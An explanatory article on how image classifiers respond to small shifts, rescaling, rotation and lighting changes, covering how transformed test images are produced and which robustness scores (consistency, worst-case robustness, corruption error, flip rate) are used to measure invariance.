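# Robustness of image classifiers to rescaling, rotation and lighting changes, and how it is measured

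## What nuisance transformations are and why classifiers were expected to ignore them

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label for it, such as "golf ball" or "elephant", usually with a score for every possible label. A *nuisance transformation* changes the pixels of the photograph but not its correct label. For example, the object may appear a little larger or further to the left, the camera may tilt, or a cloud may dim the scene. A classifier is *invariant* to such a change if its output stays the same. Often it doesn't, and sometimes a tiny change to the photograph is enough to alter the output.

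Azulay and Weiss (2018) give an early example in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* They placed a photograph of the class "lotion" inside a larger picture, filled in the surroundings with simple inpainting and then enlarged the object in tiny steps. Enlarging it by a single pixel, a change a person cannot see, was enough to make the classifier's score for the correct class collapse. The classifier was InceptionResNetV2, a strong network of its day, which labelled about 80% of test images correctly on ImageNet, the field's standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The same thing happened when they moved a white dog slightly up or down in the frame, and again with frames from a BBC film in which a polar bear barely moves. Nobody had resized the film frames or painted in a background, so those steps cannot explain the drop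 there.

Much newer models still have the weakness. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large vision models from OpenAI and Meta under nine categories of everyday edit, including brightness, contrast and JPEG compression, and found them generally not robust. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture. Across 560 images, the answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o changed for 19% under at least one sideways shift of 16 pixels or less, and the answer from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash changed for 17%. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports a similar figure, 16 to 17% of images, for the small open model Qwen3-VL-2B under shifts and under padding or cropping. These systems do more than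 classify, so the language half of the model may contribute to a changed answer, as well as the half that processes the image.

### Which changes count

The four relevant kinds of change are size, position, rotation and pose, and lighting. Separating them is useful because we can't tell from average accuracy whether a model failed on an odd pose or on a dark room. For this reason, *ImageNet-X* (2023), a set of human annotations for ImageNet's validation photographs, labels pose, size, colour and lighting separately.

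Nuisance transformations also differ in how easily a tester can produce them. Software can resize, shift, rotate or dim any existing photograph. A change of pose is harder because it can reveal surfaces the original photograph doesn't show, such as the back of a chair, so the tester needs a second photograph or a three-dimensional model. The same is true of moving a lamp to the other side of the room, which changes where the shadows fall.

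Whether a change is a nuisance depends on the question being asked about the image. Rosenfeld and colleagues, who rotated their pictures by 30 degrees, point out that rotation doesn't change the answer to "Is there an elephant in the room?" but may change the answer to "Is the ball on the left blue?" In plain classification, the standard example is a handwritten 6, which becomes a 9 when rotated by 180 degrees. Anyone testing robustness to rotation therefore has to determine first how far the images can be rotated before their labels stop being correct.

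Nuisance transformations differ from *adversarial examples* in the usual sense, where an attacker computes a separate small adjustment for each pixel to make the model err. A camera would hardly ever record the resulting pattern, whereas any slight movement of the hand will produce a one-pixel shift. The objection Azulay and Weiss mention, that nobody should expect invariance to such unnatural changes, therefore doesn't apply to small shifts. A nuisance transformation also has very few settings, such as a size factor, an angle, two offsets and a brightness level, so a tester can try many of them and pick the worst for each image. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, also use the term adversarial robustness for this kind of worst-case test, but their adversary may only choose among slightly shifted views of the same scene.

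### How the classifiers work

Most of the early measurements concern *convolutional networks*. These networks take an image as a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel, or three for a colour image. The first layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3. The network places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and records the sum of the products in a new grid. It then moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats. The finished grid, called a *feature map*, has high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. Because the weights are the same at every position, a filter that responds to a vertical edge in one part of the image responds to the same edge anywhere else.

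A *nonlinearity* follows, usually the ReLU, which replaces every negative value with zero. Without it, any number of convolutional layers would amount to one large linear filter. The next layer runs its own filters over the first layer's feature maps, so it responds to combinations of features, such as edges that form a corner or corners that form part of an ear or a wheel.

At several points the network also *subsamples*, keeping only every nth value of a feature map, where n is the *stride*. A stride of 2 in both directions keeps a quarter of the values, which saves computation and lets each later filter cover a larger part of the original image. After the last convolution, many networks apply *global pooling*, which averages each feature map over all positions. The resulting number measures how strongly a feature was present, but not where. Finally, the network computes a score for each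 class as a weighted sum of these averages and chooses the class with the highest score as the label. Training adjusts all the weights, including those in the filters, until the network correctly labels a large set of example photographs.

A *vision transformer* works without this sliding. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each image into square patches, turned each patch into a list of numbers and fed the sequence to a transformer, the kind of network already dominant in language processing. Each layer updates every patch's numbers with a weighted mixture of the numbers from all the other patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, becomes a sequence of 196 patches. Shifting the image by one pixel changes the contents of almost every patch, and the design does not make such small shifts harmless.

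A *zero-shot classifier* takes its candidate classes from the user as text and needs no training on those particular classes. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced the best-known one, CLIP, which was trained to predict which text snippet belongs to which image. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and another that does the same for text. To classify a photograph, it returns the class name whose embedding best matches that of the image. The image network can be a convolutional network or a vision transformer. If a nuisance transformation moves the image embedding far enough, another class name becomes the best match.

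### Invariance and equivariance

Write x for an image, T for a transformation such as "move three pixels to the right", and f for the classifier. The classifier is invariant to T if, for every image x,

f(T(x)) = f(x).

The output f may be the label, the full list of scores or the embedding, and the choice matters. Shifman and Weiss point out that if the embedding does not change, no label computed from it can change either. But the label can stay the same even when the embedding changes considerably, and that change may cause errors in another task that uses the embedding.

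Inside the network, invariance is usually too much to ask, and not even desirable. A feature map is supposed to record where things are. The useful property there is *equivariance*, which some authors call covariance. The feature map changes when the image does, but in a predictable way. With Φ for the computation that produces the feature map,

Φ(T(x)) = T′(Φ(x)),

where T′ is a change to the feature map that depends on T and not on the image. For a shift, T′ is simply the same shift. Invariance is the special case in which T′ does nothing.

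*Just a Matter of Scale?* (Altstidl, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with a filter that detects a plus sign. Suppose the filter is 3 by 3, with a weight of 1 on the five pixels that form the plus and −1 on the four corners. On a black image (all zeros) with a white plus of the same size (five ones), the response is 5 where the filter and the plus coincide. If the plus moves ten pixels to the right, the 5 moves with it. This property is called equivariance to shifts, and it holds for any filter and pattern as long as nothing leaves the frame.

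If the plus is doubled in size, so that each of its pixels becomes a two-by-two block, its arms are two pixels thick, and white pixels fall under the filter's negative corners wherever the filter sits near the middle. The highest response anywhere in the image is 2. If the next layer needs a 4 or a 5 to register a plus, it registers nothing. The feature map loses the pattern instead of growing with the image. Rotation causes a similar problem. After a turn of 45 degrees the plus is an ×, and the response at its centre falls to −3, which the ReLU sets to zero. The network has to learn extra filters to handle both sizes or both orientations.

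Dimming is a milder case. Halving the brightness of the image halves the filter's response, from 5 to 2.5, without moving it. The filter is therefore equivariant to dimming. But networks then add learned constants before the nonlinearity, which set thresholds for the response, and a response that exceeded its threshold at full brightness may fall below it at half brightness.

### Two reasons to expect invariance

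If every layer of a network is strictly convolutional, the layers are equivariant to shifts, meaning that their outputs move when the image moves. The last feature map then contains the same values in new places. Global pooling adds up these values regardless of place, so its output is invariant, the same as before the shift. Azulay and Weiss accept this reasoning for strictly convolutional networks. It fails for networks that use subsampling, which introduces a distortion called aliasing.

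The expectation is much older than today's networks. Kunihiko Fukushima, at the Japanese broadcaster NHK's research laboratories, wanted a machine that could read a character wherever it appeared. Most character readers of the time required someone to move the character to a standard position first. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) described a network that alternates two kinds of layer. The first contains S-cells, each of which responds to one feature in one small area. Sheets of S-cells share the same connections, which amounts to sliding a filter across the input. The second contains C-cells, each of which takes input from several S-cells that detect the same feature in neighbouring spots and responds if at least one of them does. When the feature moves slightly, a different S-cell becomes active, but the same C-cell keeps responding.

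The sheets shrink from stage to stage, from a 16 by 16 input to C-cell sheets of 10 by 10, 6 by 6 and then a single cell, and each stage tolerates a little more displacement. Fukushima (2007) explains in the encyclopedia article *Neocognitron* that this tolerance has to build up gradually, because a network that tolerated large displacements in one step would recognize the scattered parts of an "A" as an "A".

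He simulated the network and showed it the digits 0 to 4, twenty times each, at random positions and without labels. Afterwards each digit activated exactly one cell of the last layer. He reported that moving a digit or slightly changing its shape or size did not affect the response. The later article makes the broader claim that the network recognises patterns "with little effect from deformation, change in size, or shift in position".

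This was modest evidence. The paper shows examples of distorted digits that the network recognised but gives no error rate, and when Fukushima increased the number of digits to ten, the result depended critically on small details of the settings. The case for tolerance to changes in size was also weaker from the start than the case for changes in position. Shared connections handle shifts directly, but the network recognises a slightly larger digit only because the digit's parts have moved by less than the C-cells tolerate. A digit twice the size exceeds that tolerance. Still, this design inspired modern convolutional networks, and they were expected to tolerate the same changes.

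The other reason is how people train classifiers. *Data augmentation* means training on randomly transformed copies of the training images, and the most common transformation is the random crop. The usual ImageNet procedure, as Shifman and Weiss describe it, resizes a photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and cuts out a 224 by 224 square, which can sit in 33 × 33 = 1,089 positions. Over many passes through the data, the network receives the same photograph at many different offsets, always with the same label, so it should learn to ignore the offset. Many training recipes also vary the size of the crop and then stretch it to the fixed input size, so that objects appear at different scales. All three networks that Azulay and Weiss tested, including the one that failed on the lotion, had been trained with data augmentation.

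The two reasons support different kinds of invariance. If the argument from architecture held, the network would have what Azulay and Weiss call full invariance, which covers any pattern, including patterns unlike anything in the training set. Training on random crops rewards the network only for ignoring shifts of the training photographs. How well this carries over to other images has to be tested, and the network may end up with partial invariance, ignoring shifts well in pictures that resemble the training set and poorly in others. A developer's report that a classifier is invariant may therefore hold only for some images.

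Researchers disagree about how to make classifiers invariant to nuisance transformations. Some expect invariance to emerge from very large, varied training sets with data augmentation, while others want to change the architecture to guarantee it.

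## Making the transformed test images

To measure invariance, a tester needs a transformed copy of each test photograph, and how the copy is made can affect the result more than the choice of network. When Azulay and Weiss shifted images by one pixel, the same network changed its top prediction for 6% of them under one procedure and 20% under another.

### What "rescaling" can mean

Suppose a photograph measures 224 by 224 pixels, the input size of many networks, and shows a golf ball 100 pixels wide. The ball takes up 45% of the width. A tester who reports "rescaling by a factor of two" may have done any of the following:

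| Operation | Width of the ball at the network's input | Share of the frame's width | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 pixels | 45% | Nothing |
| Halve the ball, keep the frame | 50 pixels | 22% | New pixels fill the space around it |
| Halve the whole image, then enlarge it to 224 pixels again | 100 pixels | 45% | Fine detail, such as the dimples, disappears |
| Cut out the central 112 by 112 pixels and enlarge them to 224 | 200 pixels | 89% | The surroundings disappear, and the ball is blurry |

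These are different tests, so a classifier can get low-resolution images right and still fail on small objects. For a vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, the ball spans about three patches in one case, six in another and twelve or thirteen in the last. The tighter crop also removes the surrounding grass, which may have helped the network recognise the ball.

Classifiers usually come with preprocessing code that resizes every input image. If a tester doubles a whole photograph to 448 pixels and the preprocessing shrinks it back to 224, the network receives almost exactly the original image. It will score very well, but the score won't measure how it handles a change in object size. It is safer to report the object's width at the network's input, after all preprocessing.

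### How far the label holds

The subject of an image determines how far a tester can transform it before its label becomes wrong. A tester must keep the rotation of a handwritten 6 well below half a turn, but can rotate an aerial photograph of a ship by any angle because it has no right way up.

The object's size has an upper and a lower limit. The golf ball touches the edges of the frame at 2.24 times its original size. At a tenth of its original size, it is ten pixels wide, and a person might take it for a pearl. If people can't name the object either, a wrong answer from the network is not evidence about the network's invariance. Altstidl and colleagues set a minimum of 17 pixels when they built a dataset of objects at many sizes.

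Shifts and crops can cut off the part of the object that identifies it. Shifman and Weiss avoided this by keeping only photographs in which the object stayed fully visible in every crop they used. Cropping may have lowered accuracy in *Domain-Specific Self-Supervised Learning for Cuneiform Sign Representation* (2026), where a small convolutional network classified signs from cuneiform, the wedge-shaped script of ancient Mesopotamia. The network classified 58.72% of signs correctly when the preprocessing resized the whole image, and 33.99% when it used the crops and mirror flips customary for photographs. A crop may remove a wedge that distinguishes one sign from another, and a flip produces a mirror image of the sign. We can't tell from this comparison which of these lowered accuracy, because the preprocessing changed in both training and testing.

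A practical check is to have people look at the transformed images, especially the most extreme ones. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026), which tests how vision-language models respond to changes in resolution and detail, includes a human review of a random sample. The reviewers consistently judged that padding an image left its content intact. Resizing sometimes added mild blur but rarely affected anything that mattered for the task.

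### Interpolation and smoothing

To resize an image, or rotate it by almost any angle, the software has to compute new pixel values. For each pixel of the new image, it finds the corresponding point in the original. That point usually lies between pixels, so the software takes a weighted average of the pixels nearby. The *interpolation filter* is the rule that sets the weights. The nearest-neighbour filter copies the closest pixel, the bilinear filter averages the closest 2 by 2 pixels, and the bicubic filter averages the closest 4 by 4.

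Shrinking an image can also cause aliasing, in which detail too fine for the new pixel grid turns into something false. For example, when the nearest-neighbour filter halves the size of a pattern of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, it keeps every second column, so the result is all black or all white, depending on the column it starts with. The result should be grey, because the stripes would blend together when seen from further away. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) shrank a 6 by 6 test pattern to 3 by 3 in this way with two popular image libraries, and Pillow returned solid black while OpenCV returned solid white.

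The remedy is to smooth the image before shrinking it, and to smooth more the further it shrinks. Without this adjustment, a bilinear filter that shrinks an image by a factor of eight uses only 4 of the 64 pixels in each 8 by 8 block. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that Pillow widened its filter to provide this extra smoothing, but OpenCV, PyTorch and TensorFlow did not by default.

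Parmar and colleagues measured the effect of resizing software with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images by the features that a classifier network, Inception, computes from them. Identical sets have a distance of zero. The researchers shrank one set of face photographs from 1,024 to 299 pixels with different software. Pillow's bicubic and bilinear versions were 0.64 apart, while Pillow's bicubic version and PyTorch's bilinear one were 4.36 apart. The second distance is larger than the 2.98 between real faces and faces generated by StyleGAN2, a strong image generator of the time, when Pillow's bicubic filter shrank both sets.

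The libraries still differ. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (Shocher, 2026) reports that Pillow widens its filters, PyTorch and JAX do the same in their smoothing modes, and scikit-image blurs the image beforehand. OpenCV's bicubic and Lanczos filters still have a fixed width, although its "area" option averages over whole blocks.

Shocher also shrank 50 photographs from 2,047 to 255 pixels, either directly or in five steps, and classified the results with ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. In a run with three crops per photograph, the network labelled the two versions differently in 2% of cases with Pillow's Lanczos filter, 17% with Pillow's bilinear filter and 34% with scikit-image's cubic filter. Random noise of the same strength often changed as many labels or more, so the network isn't unusually sensitive to resizing. Shocher didn't check the labels against correct ones, so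 the test can't show that either version is classified more accurately. But the differences are a good reason to resize once, straight from the original, rather than save shrunken images that the classifier's preprocessing will resize again.

*SysNoise* (2023) measured how much accuracy networks lose on ImageNet when the resizing method changes between training and testing. Each network was trained with one method and tested with up to eleven. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, lost 0.75 percentage points on average and 1.69 at worst. A tiny network for microcontrollers lost 9.31 at worst, and the large vision transformers generally lost less than ResNet-50. Changing only the program that decodes the JPEG files lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.98 points.

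No filter is best for every network, because accuracy depends mostly on whether the test filter matches the one used in training. *SysNoise* reports 76.6% accuracy for a ResNet-50 trained and tested with Pillow's bilinear filter. The same network scored 75.3% with OpenCV's bilinear filter, which has the same name but produces different pixels, and 72.2% with Pillow's nearest-neighbour filter. A network trained on nearest-neighbour images lost about a point when tested with Pillow's bilinear filter. Picking a filter at random at each training step brought all the scores to within 0.7 points of each other.

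These losses occurred without any nuisance transformation, so a two-point drop in a test of smaller objects may come entirely from the filter. Rotation has the same problem, since a turn of 89 degrees recomputes every pixel, while a turn of exactly 90 degrees only moves them. Shocher rotated a smoothed photograph by 15 degrees, shifted it by a fraction of a pixel and then reversed both steps with a bicubic filter. The result differed from the starting image by about 3% of its contrast (the standard deviation of its pixel values). One useful control would be to rotate or resize each image, undo the change and classify the result. If the predicted label differs from the original image's, interpolation alone was enough to change it.

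Saving the images as JPEG files can distort them even if the earlier steps were done carefully. Parmar and colleagues saved 256-pixel face photographs as JPEGs at Pillow's default quality and measured an FID of about 21 between these and the uncompressed originals, though people could hardly tell them apart. The effect is stronger for smaller images, so a scale test that uses JPEGs adds the most distortion where the objects are smallest. PNG files avoid this problem. Wang and colleagues stored their test images as plain arrays of numbers for the same reason.

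### What fills the border

Shifting an image sideways by one pixel leaves one column empty. Turning a square image by 45 degrees leaves 17% of the frame empty, at the corners, and halving its size leaves 75% empty. The tester can fill the empty area with black, with *inpainting* (colours computed from the neighbouring pixels), with more of the real scene, or with the pixels that left the frame on the opposite side.

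Azulay and Weiss compared several of these options on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with four procedures that each change the image by one pixel:

- **Crop.** They chose a random square in the photograph and resized it to 224 by 224 pixels. For the second image, they moved the square diagonally by one pixel and repeated the resize.
- **Black embedding.** They shrank the photograph until its shorter side measured 100 pixels, placed it at a random position in a black 224 by 224 frame, and then moved it by one pixel.
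- **Inpainted embedding.** They did the same but replaced each black pixel with a weighted average of the picture's pixels near it.
- **Size change.** They left the picture where it was in the black frame and enlarged it by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101.

A person can't see the difference between the two images of a pair in any of these procedures. For the crop and the black embedding, Azulay and Weiss compared networks from two software packages, PyTorch and Keras. The table shows how often the top prediction changed:

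| Network | Crop, PyTorch | Crop, Keras | Black, PyTorch | Black, Keras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 6.2% | 5% | 18% | 11% |
| ResNet50 | 6.1% | 14% | 20% | 29% |
| DenseNet121 | 6.8% | not tested | 19% | not tested |

They ran all four procedures on the Keras networks, where the highest rates came close to 30%.

The two packages supply separately trained weights for the same architecture. The Keras version of ResNet50 was less stable than the other package's version, but the Keras version of VGG16 was more stable. A claim about ResNet50's stability is therefore incomplete without the source of the weights.

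The gap between the crop and the black embedding is harder to interpret, because the embedding both shrinks the object and surrounds it with black. Azulay and Weiss varied the size of the embedded picture and found that the newer networks changed their prediction about 30% of the time when the picture measured around 100 pixels, and about 10% of the time near 220. A larger picture also leaves less border, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of the border. Azulay and Weiss attribute the failures to images that look unlike the training photographs, an explanation that could apply to both small objects and artificial borders.

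The crop discards part of the photograph, and its two images contain slightly different scene content at the edges. Embedding keeps the whole picture in both images but adds a border that few real photographs have. With the crop, moving the square by one pixel in the original may not shift the network's input by one pixel. If the square is 448 pixels wide, for example, the input shifts by only half a pixel. Shifman and Weiss avoid this by resizing the photograph first, as in the usual ImageNet procedure, and then moving the crop window across it, so that a one-pixel move always shifts the input by one pixel.

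Moving a crop window across a larger image produces *realistic shifts*, like those from a camera turning slightly, where one column of the scene leaves the frame and a new one enters on the other side. A *cyclic shift* instead moves the column that left to the opposite edge, so it works on any image without a larger original. Cyclic shifts rearrange pixels without losing or adding information, which lets designers prove that a network is invariant to them. However, cameras don't produce cyclic shifts, and the shifted image can have a visible seam where the left and right edges of the scene meet.

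Whether the test shifts are cyclic or realistic matters when judging a claim of perfect invariance. Shifman and Weiss tested AFC, a network whose output stays the same under every cyclic shift by whole pixels. With realistic shifts of one pixel, at least one allowed shift changed AFC's label for 2.7% of the images. With shifts of nine pixels, this rose to 12.3%. The rates for an ordinary ResNet50 were much higher, at 13.6% and 30.2%. Most of AFC's benefit therefore carries over to realistic shifts, but its guarantee of invariance does not.

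The realistic tests also give fairly similar results. For a single random one-pixel shift, Shifman and Weiss found that ResNet50 changed its label 5.5% of the time, and Azulay and Weiss measured 6.1% for the PyTorch version with their crop procedure. With 1,000 images, a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

### Where the test images come from

*Pasted objects* give the tester the most control. Software cuts an object out of its photograph and places it on a new background at any size, position and angle, as in the SI-Score dataset. However, the resulting images have cut edges, mismatched lighting and sometimes a background where the object would be unlikely to appear. Any of these flaws, rather than the change being tested, may cause the classifier to choose a wrong label.

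*Vector graphics* describe shapes by their geometry, so a program can redraw them at any size without resampling. Altstidl and colleagues drew emojis this way. Handwritten digits exist only as small pixel images, so they had to resize them with bicubic interpolation, then blur each digit in proportion to its new size and sharpen the result. A network's errors on the digits may therefore partly reflect this processing. The emojis don't have that problem, but they are far simpler than photographs.

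*Generated images* come from a model that produces scenes on request. A tester can ask for the same object at a different size, but the model may change the object as well, so someone has to check every label. Generated images can also differ from photographs in ways that people don't notice. Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on photographs of churches stored as JPEGs. The generator did not fully reproduce the traces of compression, so compressing its output as JPEG brought it closer to the training set, as measured by FID.

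*Real photographs* avoid these artefacts and are the natural choice for a final check, but it is hard to change only one thing between two of them. Moving closer to an object changes the perspective, and the focus or exposure may also change between shots. Shocher used pairs of photographs that two cameras had taken of the same scenes at different zoom settings. Even a resizing filter fitted to each pair left a typical error of 2 to 3% of the brightness range, which Shocher puts down to imperfect alignment, exposure and noise. Software resizing is therefore a close but inexact substitute for a zoom lens.

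A good compromise is to start from large photographs and only shrink them, as Altstidl and colleagues did with traffic signs and aerial images. Shrinking with proper smoothing discards detail roughly as distance does, but enlarging can't add the detail a closer photograph would show.

### What a report must state

For someone else to repeat the test, the report has to give:

- the source of the images, their original size and the rule for selecting them;
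- the meaning of "rescaling", with the object's width in pixels at the network's input;
- the range and step of each transformation, and how the tester checked that the labels still hold;
- the library and its version, the filter, the smoothing setting and the order of all resizing steps, including the classifier's own preprocessing;
- the border fill and, for shifts, whether they are realistic or cyclic;
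- the program that decodes the images and the format in which the tester saved them;
- the exact model weights, along with the filter used in training if the developer discloses it;
- the random positions and angles, or better, the finished images themselves.

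## Choosing the score

The tester summarizes the classifier's outputs on the transformed images in a few numbers. The choice of score can matter more than the choice of network. In one test below, the same model under the same one-pixel shifts is stable about 98% of the time by one score and 62% by another.

### Accuracy at each size of transformation

The most direct score is accuracy, measured separately at each strength of the transformation. Write T(x, t) for image x transformed by an amount t, such as a rotation by t degrees, and y for the correct label:

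accuracy(t) = share of test images for which f(T(x, t)) = y

Plotting accuracy against t gives a curve. In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Zhang (2019) plotted accuracy against the length of a diagonal shift. A single average over the whole range loses information. Suppose one classifier scores 80, 78, 76 and 30% at rotations of 0, 15, 30 and 45 degrees, and another scores 80, 70, 60 and 54%. Both average 66%, but the first is better for a camera that never tilts beyond 30 degrees.

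Many papers report only the drop in accuracy, accuracy(0) − accuracy(t). This favours weak classifiers, which have less accuracy to lose. A classifier that falls from 50% to 45% has half the drop of one that falls from 90% to 80%, though it makes far more mistakes both before and after the change. The drop also misses changes that cancel out. If a rotation makes five correct predictions wrong and four wrong predictions correct, accuracy on 100 images drops by only one percentage point, although at least nine predictions changed.

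### Consistency and worst-case robustness

*Consistency* counts these changes directly and needs no correct labels:

consistency = average over images x and allowed transformations T of [f(T(x)) = f(x)]

The square bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 if they differ. *Worst-case robustness* makes the same comparison but keeps only the worst result for each image:

worst-case robustness = average over images x of the minimum over T of [f(T(x)) = f(x)]

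Consistency, the share of comparisons in which the label stays the same, doesn't show whether many images are slightly fragile or a few are very fragile. Suppose a tester shifts 100 images by one pixel in each of eight directions, which makes 800 comparisons, and 20 of the images change their label under exactly one shift. The label stays the same in 780 comparisons, so consistency is 97.5%. Worst-case robustness, the share of images that keep their label under all eight shifts, is 80%. If the same 20 changes were concentrated in three images (two that change under every shift and one that changes under four), consistency would still be 97.5%, but worst-case robustness would be 97%.

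Consistency suits a system that takes one picture from an unpredictable position. Worst-case robustness is more relevant if someone can keep moving the object until the label changes, or if a single wrong frame in a video triggers an alarm. Worst-case robustness can fall but never rise as the set of allowed transformations grows, so the figure means little unless the report states the set. A tester who tries only a random sample of the set can overestimate robustness, because the sample may miss a transformation that the classifier gets wrong.

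Papers also differ in which predictions they compare. Zhang's consistency measures how often the predictions for two random shifts of the same image agree, rather than how often the prediction for a shifted image agrees with that for the original. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) follows this definition, with diagonal shifts of 1 to 64 pixels and five evaluations per image. The two definitions give different numbers. If 10% of an image's shifts produce one particular wrong label and the rest don't change the label, consistency with the original is 90%, but two random shifts agree only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

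Consistency and worst-case robustness don't depend on whether the classifier's labels are right. A program that labels every photograph "golf ball" scores 100% on both, but its accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 categories is about 0.1%. In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) report that networks with their subsampling method are perfectly consistent under shifts even before training, when their predictions are still meaningless. Reports of consistency should therefore include accuracy. A better measure is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed transformation, because always giving the same label can't inflate it.

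### Change in the top class's probability

A label can change because the network's output moved a long way, or because two classes were nearly tied and a tiny movement reversed their order. To separate these cases, Azulay and Weiss also measured the *mean absolute change*. They took the class c with the highest probability for the original image and recorded how far its probability moved:

mean absolute change = average over images of |p(c | T(x)) − p(c | x)|

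In the black-frame test, the label changed for 20% of images with the PyTorch version of ResNet50 and 11% with the Keras version of VGG16. The top class's probability changed by a mean absolute value of 0.086 for ResNet50 and 0.03 for VGG16. Even if the other images didn't change at all, the average change in the images whose label changed would be only 0.43 for ResNet50 (0.086 ÷ 0.20) and 0.27 for VGG16 (0.03 ÷ 0.11). Many of VGG16's label changes were therefore fairly close decisions.

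This score has a weakness: it depends on how confident the network tends to be. If a shift reduces the gap between a two-class network's raw scores from 2 to 1, the usual conversion to probabilities gives 0.88 before the shift and 0.73 after, a change of 0.15. Dividing all raw scores by four never changes a label, but it reduces that change to 0.06. An underconfident network can thus look more stable than it is. The mean absolute change also counts an increase in the correct class's probability as instability.

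### Corruption error and flip rate

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced two scores that many later papers report. Both divide a classifier's result by that of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, because some image changes are harder than others.

The *corruption error* belongs to ImageNet-C, a test set with 15 types of damage, such as noise, fog and altered brightness, each at five levels of severity. Write E(s, c) for the classifier's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and A(s, c) for AlexNet's:

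corruption error(c) = sum of E(s, c) over the five severities ÷ sum of A(s, c) over the five severities

The average over all 15 types is the *mean corruption error*, or mCE. A classifier can lower it simply by being more accurate on clean images, so Hendrycks and Dietterich added a relative version that counts only the extra errors:

relative corruption error(c) = sum of [E(s, c) − E(clean)] ÷ sum of [A(s, c) − A(clean)]

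Under brightness changes, AlexNet's average error was 56.5% and ResNet-50's was about 32%, so ResNet-50's corruption error, the ratio of the two, is 57%. On clean images, AlexNet's error was 43.5% and ResNet-50's was 23.9%. The brightness changes therefore added 13 points to AlexNet's error and about 8 to ResNet-50's, which gives ResNet-50 a relative corruption error of 62%.

Averaged over all 15 types, the two versions rank the networks differently. ResNet-50's mCE is 76.7%, well below AlexNet's 100%, but its relative mCE is 105.0%. It makes fewer errors than AlexNet on damaged images, but its accuracy falls slightly further from its level on undamaged images. For choosing a network to deploy, total errors are the relevant measure. The relative version is more useful for judging whether a new design is itself more robust, although, like the accuracy drop, it is biased towards networks that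 start with low accuracy.

The *flip rate* measures stability over short image sequences, in which, for example, a photograph slides across the frame one pixel at a time. The *flip probability* is the share of neighbouring frames with different labels, and the flip rate divides it by AlexNet's:

flip probability = average over sequences and frames j ≥ 2 of [f(x(j)) ≠ f(x(j−1))]

flip rate = flip probability ÷ AlexNet's flip probability

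For noise, where successive frames don't build on each other, each frame is compared with the clean first frame. Hendrycks and Dietterich left class probabilities out of the score because networks differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy.

Dividing by AlexNet's percentage can mislead a reader who wants to know what will fail most often. ResNet-50 flipped on about 3% of neighbouring frames for brightness and 11% for changes of size, calculated from its flip rates of 62% and 48% and AlexNet's raw percentages of 4.89% and 23.53%. The flip rates make brightness look like the greater problem because AlexNet flipped much less often for brightness than for size. A report should give the raw percentages too.

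Comparing neighbouring frames also misses slow drift. In a sequence of 31 frames, a label that changes at frame 6 and stays wrong to the end counts as one flip in 30 comparisons, while a label that is wrong for a single frame and is then correct again counts as two. Comparing every frame with the first would reverse this ranking.

### When the label holds but the embedding moves

Shifman and Weiss applied consistency and worst-case robustness to two different outputs of the same network. One was the label. The other was the nearest neighbour: they used the embedding to find the most similar picture among about 1,300 others of the same class, and checked whether a shift changed which picture came first. The table shows their results for DINOv2, a vision transformer from Meta that learned from photographs without labels, under realistic shifts:

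| Score for DINOv2 | Up to 1 pixel | Up to 3 pixels | Up to 5 pixels | Up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, label | 97.60% | 96.66% | 96.21% | 95.87% |
| Worst-case robustness, label | 93.45% | 88.50% | 86.26% | 84.16% |
| Consistency, nearest neighbour | 84.77% | 79.26% | 76.62% | 74.79% |
| Worst-case robustness, nearest neighbour | 62.42% | 40.74% | 32.68% | 26.91% |

The same experiment on one-pixel shifts can give DINOv2 a failure rate of 38% or 2.4%, depending on the score. DINOv2's accuracy was 84.11%. If all the figures come from the same images, it labels between 77.6% and 84.1% of them correctly under every one-pixel shift. The lower bound assumes that every image with an unstable label was correct before the shift.

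The nearest-neighbour test records which picture is closest, not how far the embedding moved, so it doesn't establish Shifman and Weiss's claim that the representation changes significantly for about 40% of the images. Among 1,300 pictures of one class, several may be almost equally close. If two are at distances of 1.000 and 1.001, a negligible movement can swap their order. One of the paper's examples suggests that this happens. Across 1,024 crops of a photograph of a baby with a lens cap, the nearest neighbour alternated between four pictures that resembled the original. Every candidate also belongs to the correct class, so swapping one for another is not a classification error.

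The score also depends on the dataset. On Places365, a set of scene photographs, DINOv2's accuracy was 49.03%, but its worst-case nearest-neighbour robustness was 74.94%, higher than on ImageNet.

The label rows give the relevant failure rates for testing a classifier, which are 2.4% for a random one-pixel shift and 6.55% for the worst one. The nearest-neighbour rows matter for systems that must return one particular picture, such as a search for the source of a copied photograph. A tester has to measure the distance to find out whether the embedding really moved.

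### Measuring distances between embeddings

Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, proposed a family of such measures. For invariance, they transform an image in every allowed way, average the outputs, and measure how far each output lies from that average:

deviation = average over images x and transformations T of distance(f(T(x)), average output for x)

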